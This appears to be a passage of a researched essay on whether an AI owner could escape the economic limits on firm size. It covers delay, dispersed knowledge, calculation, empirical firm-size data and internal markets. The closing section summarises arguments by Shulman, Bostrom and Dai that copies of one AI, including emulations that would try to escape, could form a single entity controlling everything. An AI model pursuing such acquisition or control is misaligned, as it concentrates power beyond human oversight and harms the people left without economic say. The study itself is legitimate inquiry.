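As a simple case, suppose demand at each office has a correlation of 0.9 with its level one period earlier and no correlation with demand at other offices. Information that is d periods old can predict 0.9^(2d) of the variation in an office's demand, which is 81% after one period and 10% after 11. Assume also, as in an illustration in the paper, that a forecast can use at most 2^(d−1) observations that are no more than d periods old. The table shows the largest share of the variation in total demand that a firm could predict.

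| Offices in the firm | 1 step per period | 2 steps per period | 10 steps per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,024 | 13% | 35% | 81% |
| 1,048,576 | 1.6% | 12% | 66% |

At the slowest speed, 1,024 separate single-office firms could each predict 81% of the variation in their own demand, but if they merged, the combined firm could predict at most 13%. At ten times that speed, the merged firm predicts as well as each separate firm did at the slowest speed, and even a firm with a million offices predicts most of the variation.

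Van Zandt and Radner prove that firms have a size limit in a case like this one, where offices have unrelated demand and the cost of an error rises with its square, as long as some firm can make forecasts worth their cost. But merging would bring no benefit in such a case even without delay, because returns to scale would be constant. In another example they construct, large firms would have lower average costs if calculation were instantaneous, but delay gives a firm with a single office the lowest average cost. This example is stronger evidence for a limit because delay outweighs a real advantage of size, though it depends on detailed assumptions about demand and how fast the staff work.

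Delay sometimes sets no limit on firm size. Suppose every office faces the same underlying demand plus random noise, and a large firm can tolerate proportionately larger errors, for example because it has more storage space. A forecast based on a few offices is then useful for all of them. Without reading every report it receives, a large firm can make the same forecast as a small firm, scale it up, and spread the cost over more offices, so its average cost is no higher and usually lower.

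So how much this limit matters depends on what a firm owns. A firm with 10,000 similar solar farms might learn most of what it needs by checking a sample of them, but that would not work if it owned 10,000 unrelated businesses.

### Delegating some decisions

In Van Zandt and Radner's model, a firm can make only one decision at a time. Real firms let divisions make some decisions using more recent information. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) compares a head office that distributes resources directly to n shops with one that distributes them to divisions, each of which divides its share among its own shops.

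In his model, an office needs 4 + log₂ m periods to allocate resources among m units. With 1,024 shops, a head office working alone therefore acts on information 14 periods old. If it creates 32 divisions of 32 shops each, the divisions act on information only 9 periods old. The head office must then wait for the divisions' figures, so its own information is 18 periods old, but it uses this only to divide resources among the divisions. The total number of calculations rises by 4%, from 3,073 to 3,201.

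Delegation allows a larger firm, but head office's decisions are worth less as the firm grows because its information gets older. Van Zandt finds that firm size has no limit if managers cost nothing, since even a very small benefit from head office is worth having, but that there is a best size if managers are paid. Van Zandt later found again that delegation makes larger hierarchies worthwhile, but that delay and administrative costs together still limit them.

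Delay is a weak reason for an AI with very cheap staff to stop acquiring things. Old information at the center reduces what the center can add to a new division, but the division can still run itself. Van Zandt makes a similar point about Geanakoplos and Milgrom's model of managers with limited attention, in which two firms can always merge without losing anything. One becomes a subsidiary of the other, and its new supervisor doesn't have to learn anything about it. The model limits firm size only with further restrictions, including that the hierarchy is balanced and that managers can observe individual shops but not summaries of whole divisions.

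### If the environment speeds up too

Faster processing helps a firm only if the world doesn't speed up by the same amount. In the forecasting example, a firm that can take ten steps per period benefits greatly if demand keeps changing at its old pace. But if rivals also use fast AI and their moves make demand change ten times as quickly, the first column of the table applies again, and a firm with 1,024 offices can predict at most 13% of the variation.

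Van Zandt and Radner's theory seems to imply that better computers should make firms larger, but a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked computers to smaller firms. Van Zandt and Radner suggested that when every firm has better technology, each firm's competitive environment also changes more quickly, which makes managerial delay more harmful. They did not model this and said it needed more research.

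Other models support part of that explanation. Van Zandt found that the best firm size falls when conditions change faster, which he thought fitted the common view that firms had downsized to respond more quickly. In *Market Contingent Managerial Hierarchies*, Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt studied a monopolist launching a new product in an uncertain market and also found that faster change leads to a smaller management staff. But neither result shows that AI would speed up a firm's environment as much as it speeds up the firm.

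How much an AI gains from speed probably varies a great deal between kinds of assets. Prices, bids and software can change as fast as the programs that set or write them can run, so an AI that trades against similar AIs may gain little from its speed. But wheat takes months to ripen and a ship takes weeks to cross an ocean, whoever manages them. An AI that does a day's reading in a second could combine reports from a billion fields in about half a minute, and the fields would have changed very little by then.

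An AI could also gain a temporary advantage by speeding up before its rivals do. Until they caught up, it could manage more than they could with equally recent information, and it might buy some of them. That would remove one source of rapid change, because the rivals it bought would no longer be trying to outmaneuver it.

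## Can a central owner know enough to direct everything it owns?

An AI could quickly combine reports from a vast number of holdings, but this would help only if the reports contained the facts that mattered. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is never reported. He was criticizing government plans for a whole country's production, but a private owner with enormous holdings would face a similar difficulty because it too would have to decide from a distance how to use each thing it owned.

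### Why the person on the spot knows more

Hayek pointed out that nobody ever knows everything about people's wants and the available resources. Each person holds a few pieces of that knowledge, and the pieces are incomplete and often contradict one another. If one mind did know everything, finding the best use for the resources would be a matter of logic.

Some of the knowledge a central owner needs is scientific, and a committee of experts could perhaps assemble it. The rest is local, such as knowing that a machine is standing idle this week or that a warehouse has spare stock that could fill a gap in supplies. A shipper earns a living from this kind of knowledge by finding freighters that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek thought it was as useful as knowing a better production technique. Like Kaldor, he thought planning was a problem only because conditions keep changing.

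Statistics can't give the center this knowledge, in his view, because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. A table might show 400 tons of steel in stock, but a decision about one bridge may depend on which grade of steel is in which town. So the person on the spot has to decide, but that person knows little about the rest of the economy.

Prices make up for what each person doesn't know. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, the price of tin rises, and firms that use tin cut back without needing to know why. Demand then rises for substitutes, and after that for whatever can replace the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although only a handful know what happened.

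Hayek added that even a single mind with complete data would need something like prices. It couldn't rework its entire plan after every small change, so it would have to give each scarce resource a number showing its worth in other uses. An AI that directed everything it owned would therefore need such numbers too, though it might be able to calculate them itself.

### Can an owner calculate without a market?

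Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that a central planner could not work out whether a project was worth its costs. He imagined a state that owns all the factories, mines and machines but lets people trade consumer goods. The state can learn from this trade how much people want wine or oil. But suppose it is considering a new railroad, which would make transport cheaper but use up iron, coal, machinery and labor. To compare the savings with the costs, officials need to express them all in one unit. Money can serve as that unit only if the goods have prices, and steel has no price if the state owns every steelworks and never sells any steel.

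Large companies seem to show that a central owner can know enough, because their divisions keep separate accounts and head office can see which ones do well. Mises answered that the accountants take their figures from markets outside the company.

In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, Rothbard (1962) used this answer to argue that the size of private firms is limited. In his example, the Jones Company spends 100 ounces of gold on inputs for its first plant, which makes an intermediate good. A second plant uses that good and 15 ounces' worth of labor and land to make a product that sells for 140 ounces. If other firms sell the intermediate good for 103 ounces, Jones can calculate that its first plant turned 100 ounces into 103, a return of 3% when the going interest rate is 5%. The second plant turned 118 ounces into 140, a return of about 19% (Rothbard printed 29%, apparently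 by mistake). Jones might do better to close the first plant and buy the good from another firm.

If nobody else makes or sells the intermediate good, Jones knows only that 115 ounces became 140, so he can't tell whether either plant is losing money. Rothbard concluded that every capital good needs an outside market, so one firm could never profitably own a whole economy. He thought this was true whether the owner was a state, a cartel or a private person. His argument gives another answer to Coase's question about why one big firm doesn't carry on all production. In *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, Klein counts it among the first discussions to adopt Coase's framework explicitly.

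This limit depends on a firm's share of each market rather than on its size. A company with a million employees would avoid it if it made only goods that others also sell. The problem would arise on a small scale in a firm of fifty people that makes a unique part for its own machines. Rothbard seems to have overstated the problem when he called any estimate without an outside price completely arbitrary, since Jones could, for example, ask another manufacturer for a quote. Even Mises allowed that planners might value a machine by working out what they would lose without it, although he didn't think they could turn the result into a money price.

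### What more computing power would solve

A central owner faces four knowledge problems that arguments about AI and central planning often treat as one. It has to move knowledge to wherever it makes decisions, process that knowledge, get people to reveal what they know, and create knowledge that nobody has yet.

Computing power helps most with processing. In a foreword to Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev recalls a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that a fully checked and balanced plan for next year would be ready in 30,000 years with the help of computers. If all of that time were spent on calculation, doubling computing speed 15 times would cut it to less than a year. Rothbard complained that Hayek and another economist, Lionel Robbins, had once based their argument on the millions of equations a planner would need to solve, which allowed others to reply that fast computers could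 solve the equations.

Moving knowledge to a central owner is partly a computing problem. An AI that could read every site's original records wouldn't need to reduce its steel to a single total, and it could search video and recorded speech as well as tables. But to learn what nobody had recorded, it would need cameras, sensors or somebody at the site.

Getting people to reveal what they know is mostly a matter of giving them a reason to. A foreman who sees that the largest local customer is leaving may keep quiet if reporting it could get the site closed. Outsiders also have reasons to hide things, since a seller gains nothing by admitting the lowest price they would accept. More computing power would help an owner check what people say against other evidence, but it wouldn't give them a reason to speak. Teams of AI agents can also fail to pool facts that none of them has a reason to hide,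 so fixing motives wouldn't solve the whole problem.

Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries something. Nobody knows whether a new restaurant will fill its tables until it opens, and a manufacturer may discover a cheaper method only because a rival has cut its prices. An AI could think of more things to try and choose better among them, but it would still have to try them to find out which ones work.

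### A model of headquarters and local managers

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested in a commentary that AI may have changed the terms of the debate even if Hayek was right about decentralization, but he gave no model. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) provides one, with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafes in a chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafes. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighborhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and bargain over the proceeds.

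Headquarters and the two managers divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. The three could join one at a time in six possible orders, and each is paid the average of what they add by joining across those orders. The managers can't do business with each other without headquarters, so a manager who joins before headquarters adds only what they could earn alone. This happens in three of the six orders. In one order the manager joins when only headquarters is there, and in the other two the manager joins last.

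Ownership matters because it determines what people could earn if negotiations broke down. A manager who owns the cafe could keep running it and still profit from having learned local tastes, while a manager who doesn't own it would get nothing for that effort.

Suppose a little extra effort by a manager adds 1 to what that manager and headquarters can earn together from one cafe. If headquarters directs both cafes jointly, the same effort adds λ, which is at least 1. A manager who owns the cafe but works without headquarters gets α from it, which is between 0 and 1. The part of a manager's reward that depends on who owns the cafes is then:

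- λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafes
- 1/6 + α/2 if each manager owns one

Central ownership gives managers more reason to make an effort when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α

Owning both cafes never reduces headquarters' reason to invest, so if this condition holds, central ownership produces more in total. If managers could get a fifth of the value without headquarters (α = 0.2), joint direction would have to make their effort at least 1.6 times as valuable. If they could get nothing, any gain from coordination would be enough. Central ownership can also produce more when the condition fails, for instance if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers' effort.

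### When knowledge cannot change hands

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then assume that a cafe is useless without its manager's local knowledge, and that the manager can't pass this knowledge on. Even if headquarters owns both cafes, when it deals with one manager, the other cafe is worth nothing because its manager is absent. The effort therefore adds 1 instead of λ. The manager's reward is 1/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership, so managers should own the cafes no matter how large the gains from coordination are. Headquarters loses nothing under local ownership, since it couldn't run either cafe alone.

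This is Hayek's conclusion, but for a different reason. All three parties end up working together whoever owns the cafes, so the central owner never makes a bad decision out of ignorance. Central ownership does worse only because managers put less effort into learning about their neighborhoods. An owner whose managers did their best without a share of the proceeds would avoid this problem, but might still face the difficulties Hayek described.

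AI weakens the result by making local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the examples of digitized archives, fleets of self-driving cars that pool what they learn on the road, and systems that learn good workers' habits from transcripts of their work. AI also finds patterns that no person had noticed, as in fraud detection. Once headquarters can acquire a cafe together with the knowledge needed to run it, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

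AI can also transfer expertise from headquarters to every cafe, and local managers may then be able to do without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central ownership to prevail where the cafes depend heavily on one another.

### When headquarters can't take everything in

An extended version has N managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K̄ of their cafes. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

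λ > (N/K̄) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With two cafes and enough capacity for both, this is the earlier condition. For a chain of 100 cafes with α = 0.2, the gain from coordination has to exceed the following:

| Cafes headquarters can process | Required λ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 12.0 |

The same formula gives a rough limit on size. If coordination triples the value of effort and headquarters can process 100 cafes, the condition holds for chains of up to 249. With ten times the capacity, it holds for chains of about 2,500. By contrast, in Williamson's model a small improvement in the compliance rate can make the best size of a firm many times larger.

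Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI raises K̄, the limit on how much headquarters can process, because models can read hundreds of pages at once, look up facts in huge databases and work faster than before. But their equations probably understate the appeal of large holdings. In the equations, if headquarters owns a cafe but can't process its information, the cafe contributes nothing when headquarters works only with that cafe's manager. In reality, headquarters might let the manager keep running the cafe as before.

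### Evidence that decisions are moving to the center

In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give both as examples of centralization through information technology.

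The four largest firms' share of US retail rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Studies find that firms that spend heavily on information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

The retail cases show that headquarters can take over decisions that shop managers used to make, at least for standard products. The national figures are weaker evidence, since concentration can rise for other reasons, such as mergers, and most of the change came before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems. The 1994 study that Brynjolfsson co-wrote linked computers to smaller firms, so information technology may not always lead to larger ones.

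Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local for several reasons. Machines may lack information about rare situations or unusual tastes, and in 2025 people were still better than machines at reading faces and folding laundry, although the two expected such advantages to shrink. Distance will matter even if AI makes every decision. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act without waiting for instructions, and trading programs gain from being close to the exchange because delays of milliseconds matter. Contracts between machines would also not cover every event, so a local machine may need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens.

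Law and public opinion may also limit centralization. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can prevent data from being combined, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot. Even without such rules, many people may want a human judge to decide prison sentences. These restrictions would affect an AI owner however capable it is, but legislators can change the rules.

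### Replies from the Austrian school

Economists of the Austrian school, which follows Mises and Hayek, mostly deny that AI has changed much. Boettke and Giguère argue in *Markets and Machines* that AI can't close the information gaps that limit planners or replace the market's process of discovery. Some AI developers agree. A post on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx 2026) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as saying that central planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held, and that a centralized intelligence would face the same challenge.

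Davidson's *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (2024) gives one of the fuller versions of this case. He distinguishes information, which a machine can collect, from knowledge that arises only when people act. He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Most people can't say what they would pay for a can of sparkling water until they have to choose, perhaps at an airport with a free drinking fountain, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day. An AI could predict sales from the weather, but on this view it couldn't know a person's preference before the choice that forms it.

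A shopkeeper doesn't know it either, and finds out by offering the can at a price. An AI that owned the shop could do the same. The example is therefore a good reason to keep shops, but it is much weaker evidence about how many of them one owner could run.

Davidson's other main objection is that AI learns from past data, while entrepreneurs act on hunches about an uncertain future. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, similarly argues that a planned economy would lose its entrepreneurs and that no AI could replace them. Davidson had in mind models trained on existing text, but an AI that ran a business could try a product, see who bought it and adjust. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an early attempt in which Anthropic had a model make every key decision for a small shop. The model made some absurd choices and earned no profit, but it was gathering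 new information about its customers.

Davidson also uses the history of General Motors to argue that planning inside a firm depends on outside information. In the early 1920s the company built an elaborate system of financial controls, then discovered in a 1924 downturn that it had no reliable data on its own car sales. Its president, Alfred Sloan, had dealers send in reports and hired an outside firm to count new registrations. The episode supports Davidson's point, but Sloan solved the problem by getting more local information to headquarters, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make easier.

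Austrian economists disagree about what the obstacle is. In the Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), Ammous dismisses Hayek's argument about knowledge as imprecise. He follows Mises in blaming the absence of property rights, because planners can't calculate properly when nobody owns the capital or bears its loss. This objection seems not to apply to a private AI conglomerate, because the conglomerate or its owner would lose money when its plans failed. Rothbard's version of the objection would still apply if the conglomerate bought up entire markets, because without other owners, prices would disappear.

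### Planning and the outside test

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen gives a different reason for keeping markets. Gwern observes that companies already solve planning problems with millions of variables, and argues that markets are useful mainly as a check on such plans. A company judges its staff and projects by internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which give quick and detailed feedback but may be the wrong things to aim for. Profit and bankruptcy are much slower tests. A bankruptcy doesn't show which of a million decisions was to blame, but a company can't avoid it forever by choosing flattering measures.

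Gwern compares this with a method DeepMind used to train AI players for a team video game. Each player learned from points it received during a match, which was much faster than learning only from wins and losses. But a player could collect points and still lose, so DeepMind also replaced players that kept losing with altered copies of better ones.

A very large owner could be run badly for a long time before competition put it out of business. Gwern notes that a company like Sears may take decades to fail, and an owner with larger reserves and fewer rivals could last even longer. Its managers might keep improving the wrong measure, and customers would have few alternatives. More computing power wouldn't necessarily help, because managers could use it to pursue a bad target more efficiently.

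One answer is to create markets inside the organization. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests giving departments more money and computing power when they perform well. The idea goes back at least to 1936, when the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up.

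Suppose an owner has two plants that use tin. The first makes goods worth 20√x on the market from x tons, and the second makes goods worth 10√y from y tons. Headquarters knows neither formula. It announces an internal price of p per ton, and each plant orders tin until another ton would add only p to its sales. The first plant orders (10/p)² tons and the second orders (5/p)², for a total of 125/p². If headquarters has 125 tons, the plants order all of it at a price of 1, with 100 tons going to the first plant and 25 to the second.

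Now a mine closes and only 80 tons are left. Orders at the old price exceed the supply by 45 tons, so headquarters raises the price until orders match supply, at 1.25. The plants then take 64 and 16 tons. No other split would earn more, and headquarters has found this one without learning how either plant works.

The method depends on managers placing honest orders. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the same edition of Mises's essay, Hayek objected that Lange's board would need an army of inspectors and had no good way to motivate managers or stop them from cheating. Mises had already rejected markets between state enterprises, arguing that a coal syndicate and an iron syndicate couldn't form a real price unless each owned what it traded. An AI owner might deal with Hayek's objection if its plant managers shared its aims. Mises's objection is harder to answer for long-term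 investments, because the value of a new mine depends on guesses about the next twenty years, and outside investors bet their own money on such guesses. The owner could have several units make competing forecasts and fund those with the best record, but it would wait years for the results, and units that ran on the same model might all make the same mistake.

Internal markets also need a reliable measure of success. The tin example works because both plants sell to outside customers, and their sales show what the tin is worth. If headquarters chose the measure, the competing units could all pursue the same wrong target. Gwern adds that companies make limited use of internal markets and show little sign of expanding it, though that may be because people are hard to organize.

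An owner could keep some outside prices by leaving part of every market to other firms, but it is unclear how much it would have to leave. Rothbard noted that if Jones had sold its intermediate good on the market, the price might have fallen from 103 ounces to 102, so even in that example the outside price is slightly misleading. If an owner held 99% of the world's tin, the price of the last 1% would be a poor guide to the value of the rest. An AI would therefore have some reason to stop before it owned whole markets, but it could own far more than any company does today before it reached that point.

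## Does size make real firms less efficient?

If loss of control, delay and scattered knowledge make large firms as inefficient as the theories imply, there should be signs of it in those firms' results. These signs are hard to find, partly because large firms also benefit from their size.

### A test on large manufacturers

*Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2002) is one of the few studies to examine directly whether size makes firms less efficient. Canbäck, a management consultant, had often been struck by how inefficient large corporations were, even though most were very successful. The study, a doctoral thesis, uses data on the 784 US manufacturing firms with more than $500 million in sales in 1998 to test whether they suffered from the four disadvantages of size that Williamson had described in 1975.

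Companies don't publish figures for alienation or distorted messages, so Canbäck used indirect measures. In a summary with the same title, Canbäck (2004) lists how many firms had data for each measure and how that measure was related to performance, after allowing for the other measures. Growth is the annual rate over five years, and profitability is the return on shareholders' money minus the cost of that money.

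| Disadvantage | Stand-in | Firms with data | Link to growth | Link to profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alienated employees | Labor cost per employee | 146 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Insulated executives | Company age; officers' years with the firm | 638; 163 | −0.61 | −0.47 |
| Weak incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | 489 | −0.06 | −0.37 |
| Distorted communication | Layers in the hierarchy | 386 | +0.09 | −0.16 |

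A link of −0.61 means a firm one standard deviation higher on that measure grew 0.61 standard deviations more slowly. Seven of the eight links are negative, as Williamson would have predicted. But only two, −0.61 and −0.37, are strong enough that chance would produce them less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship.

After removing the weakest links from the model, Canbäck judged that the data supported three of the four predictions, but not the one about distorted communication. Distorted communication is the disadvantage closest to Williamson's 1967 model, and the one that would matter most for an organization whose members all wanted the same thing. The test could easily have missed its effect, though, because the firms varied little in their number of layers, with a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of only 0.8. A count of layers also doesn't measure how much of a message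 gets through them. Canbäck pointed out that it isn't clear why information should suffer more inside a firm than when it travels a similar distance through a market.

The two strong links have other possible explanations. Old companies tend to be in mature industries, where growth is slow regardless of who runs the company, and Canbäck did not adjust for industry. Research spending lowers a company's reported profit that year, even if the research raises profit later. High pay, the stand-in for alienation, is also ambiguous, since it may mean that people dislike working for a firm or that the firm employs many engineers.

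The results also depended on how Canbäck set up the model. At first, firms with insulated executives appeared more profitable, not less. Canbäck suspected that this was because unprofitable firms tend to disappear, so a firm that has lasted a century is probably a good one. When he allowed for this by adding a separate link between age and profit, the relationship became negative, but it was no longer strong enough to rule out chance.

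### What large firms gain in return

Economies of scale offset some of the losses. Canbäck found that they raised profitability but had no effect on growth. But his measure of these economies, fixed costs squared, divided by sales, tends to be higher in larger firms even if they gain nothing from their size. Firms also seemed to do better if they were well governed, divided themselves into separate businesses with their own managers, and kept to activities that drew on the same skills and equipment.

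The gains and losses roughly canceled out, so Canbäck concluded that the average large firm may have neither an advantage nor a disadvantage compared with smaller ones. He also roughly estimated that if the 100 largest firms kept the benefits of size without the bureaucratic costs, their growth would rise by about 4 percentage points a year and their profitability by about half a point. Their combined market value might rise from $4.8 trillion to $5.4 trillion.

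If this is right, bureaucracy mostly slows large firms' growth. Canbäck took it as support for the economist Edith Penrose's 1959 argument that the limits on a firm are limits on how fast it can grow. A firm that grows by 2% a year instead of 6% takes 35 years to double in size instead of 12. A similar effect would delay an AI's acquisitions without limiting its eventual size.

### Is there a maximum size?

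Canbäck observed that no US business had more than a million employees. The largest at the time was Walmart, which had 910,000 in 1998. In its annual filing for the year to January 2026, Walmart reported about 2.1 million employees, 1.6 million of them in the US. About 68% of the US employees were full-time, so Walmart had more than a million full-time employees in the US alone.

This rules out a million people as a fixed maximum, but it is weaker evidence against a limit on the number of layers in the hierarchy. If each manager supervises seven people, growing from 910,000 people to 2.1 million adds less than half a layer.

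Walmart has also grown largely by opening more stores, which is probably easier to manage than adding unrelated businesses. *Firm Growth through New Establishments* (Hyatt, Mukoyama and Sager, 2022) found that the average US firm grew between 1990 and 2014 mainly by adding locations rather than workers at each location, and that this was especially true of the very largest firms.

*U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) used census data on about 5.5 million US firms and found that the chance of a firm having at least s employees is roughly proportional to 1/s, a pattern called Zipf's law. If we sort firms into classes that each cover sizes three times as large as the class before, each class should contain about a third as many firms as the one before. If there were one best size for a firm, we would instead expect many firms to be close to it and few to be much larger.

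| Employees in 1997 | Firms | Compared with the class before |
|---|---|---|
| 1,094–3,280 | 4,909 | 33% |
| 3,281–9,841 | 1,657 | 34% |
| 9,842–29,524 | 610 | 37% |
| 29,525–88,573 | 178 | 29% |
| 88,574–265,720 | 48 | 27% |
| 265,721–797,161 | 6 | 13% |
| 797,162 or more | 0 | 0% |

The rule works well until the last two rows. There were 54 firms with at least 88,574 employees, so about 18 of them should have had at least three times that many, but only six did. Something may have limited the growth of the very largest firms.

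Zipf's law may also be the wrong curve. *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2018) used better statistical methods and confidential census records for nearly all private employers outside farming. It found that a lognormal distribution fits better, even among very large firms. In a lognormal distribution, very large firms become rare faster than Zipf's law predicts, but there is still no maximum size.

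A lognormal distribution of firm sizes can arise even if size has no effect on efficiency. Suppose every firm grows or shrinks by a random percentage each year, with the same odds whatever its size. After many years, there will be many small firms and a few enormous ones that happened to have a long run of good years. So the distribution is evidence against a single best size, but it can't show whether managing a large firm is expensive.

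### A century of growing concentration

Large US corporations have also grown relative to smaller ones for most of the past century. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses figures from a century of US tax publications. The largest 0.1% of corporations owned 47% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88% by 2018. The share of the largest 1% rose from 70% to 97%. Manufacturing and mining became concentrated mostly before the 1970s, and services, retail and wholesale mostly afterward.

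Canbäck had reported that manufacturing was no more concentrated than before, and that employment at large manufacturers had fallen from 16 million in 1979 to 11 million in 1994. The two accounts differ partly because Canbäck relied on studies of individual markets and on employment, while Kwon and colleagues measured each firm's share of a whole sector or of the economy. A company that enters many new markets can own more of the economy without dominating any one of them. It can also add machines and buildings while cutting staff.

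Larger firms took business from smaller ones over those hundred years, which suggests that being large wasn't a serious handicap overall. But management costs may still have been high. Economists have also attributed the trend to new technology, weak antitrust enforcement, low interest rates and an aging population. A limit on size may have existed the whole time and risen as technology improved.

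### Why firm sizes can't settle the question

A firm may stop growing long before its managers are overwhelmed. The only bakery in a small town has no reason to bake twice as much bread, even if its owner could easily run a second shop. Lenders may refuse to finance an expansion, or regulators may forbid it. Until the 1990s, US law stopped many banks from opening branches in other states. The telephone company AT&T had about a million employees before an antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984. Because the government ended its growth, we can infer little from its size about how much larger it could have become.

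Comparing large firms with small ones can also hide a real cost of size. In Lucas's model, where a manager of talent x gets x·n^γ from n workers, hiring stops when another worker would add only the wage w:

γ·x·n^(γ−1) = w

Output per worker is x·n^(γ−1), which equals w/γ. This doesn't depend on the manager's talent, so output per worker is the same in every firm. With γ = 0.8, it is 1.25 times the wage whether a firm has ten employees or ten thousand. A researcher who compared these firms would see no penalty for size. But if any of them doubled its workforce under the same manager, output would rise by only 74%, and output per worker would fall by 13%. The comparison misses this penalty because better managers run the larger firms and each firm stops growing at its own limit.

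The sample may also leave out companies that grew too big to manage, because they went bankrupt, sold off divisions or shrank below the $500 million in sales that Canbäck required. The remaining firms coped best with their size, so being large probably hurts firms more on average than the results suggest. Canbäck also had no small firms in his sample, so he could only compare large firms with very large ones.

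### What happened when management became easier

Another approach is to see what firms did when managing them became easier. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf did part of this in *The Flattening Firm* (2006), using records of managers' jobs and reporting lines at more than 300 large US companies from 1986 to 1999. The average number of people reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter.

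So even within the same group of large companies, a top manager's span of control isn't fixed. If each layer loses 10% of an order, 73% of it survives three layers, compared with 66% for four. But a chief executive with seven subordinates has less time for each, which could cancel the gain. Rajan and Wulf measured reporting lines, not how well orders were passed down, and they could not establish that technology caused the change.

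In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested a prediction of Garicano's theory, that people solve more problems themselves when knowledge is easier to acquire and ask their managers more often when communication is easier.

The four economists surveyed manufacturers in the US and Europe. They measured plant managers' freedom by asking, for example, how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters. For production workers, they asked who set the pace of work and who assigned tasks. They then compared the answers with the software each firm used.

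Plant managers had more freedom in firms with planning software that showed them data on stock, orders and production. In firms that used computers for design and manufacturing, workers had more freedom and each manager supervised more people. Firms with internal computer networks, which make it easier to consult someone higher up, gave employees less freedom and made more decisions at the top.

Firms that already trusted their plant managers might simply have bought more planning software. To check this, the economists looked at differences in adoption that had little to do with how a firm was run. Firms closer to the German headquarters of SAP, a leading maker of such software, were more likely to use it, and firms in countries with expensive telecommunications were less likely to have networks. Using these differences made the results stronger.

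These findings may explain why earlier studies of computers and firms seemed to disagree, since those studies counted both kinds of tool as "computers". But the findings are about who makes decisions, not how large a firm can get before its costs rise. An AI model is both kinds of tool. A plant manager can ask it how to fix a machine, and headquarters can use it to read every report from the plant.

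## Which of these limits would copies of one AI escape?

Companies can't copy their best managers, and they can rarely get thousands of employees to want the same thing. An operator can run as many copies of an AI as the available computers allow, and the copies might all have the same aims. Several writers have concluded that an organization of such copies would escape most of the disadvantages of being large.

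### The case for one enormous firm

Shulman (2010) made this argument before today's language models existed. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. An emulation that cared mainly about itself would try to escape, so Shulman expected competition to favor "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for common aims.

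These groups would also have unusually reliable staff. Copies of one saved emulation start with the same motives, so an owner could test some of them in staged situations and have good reason to trust the rest. Experience might later change a copy's values, but copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh ones from the saved version. Shulman thought a government could staff a whole army or bureaucracy this way.

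The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He describes a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the inefficiencies that arise when members of a large group have different goals (extract reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*).

Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and that most of this cost comes from differences in what people value. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, Dai argued, almost all of that cost would disappear, and the ordinary advantages of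 size would favor ever larger firms. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

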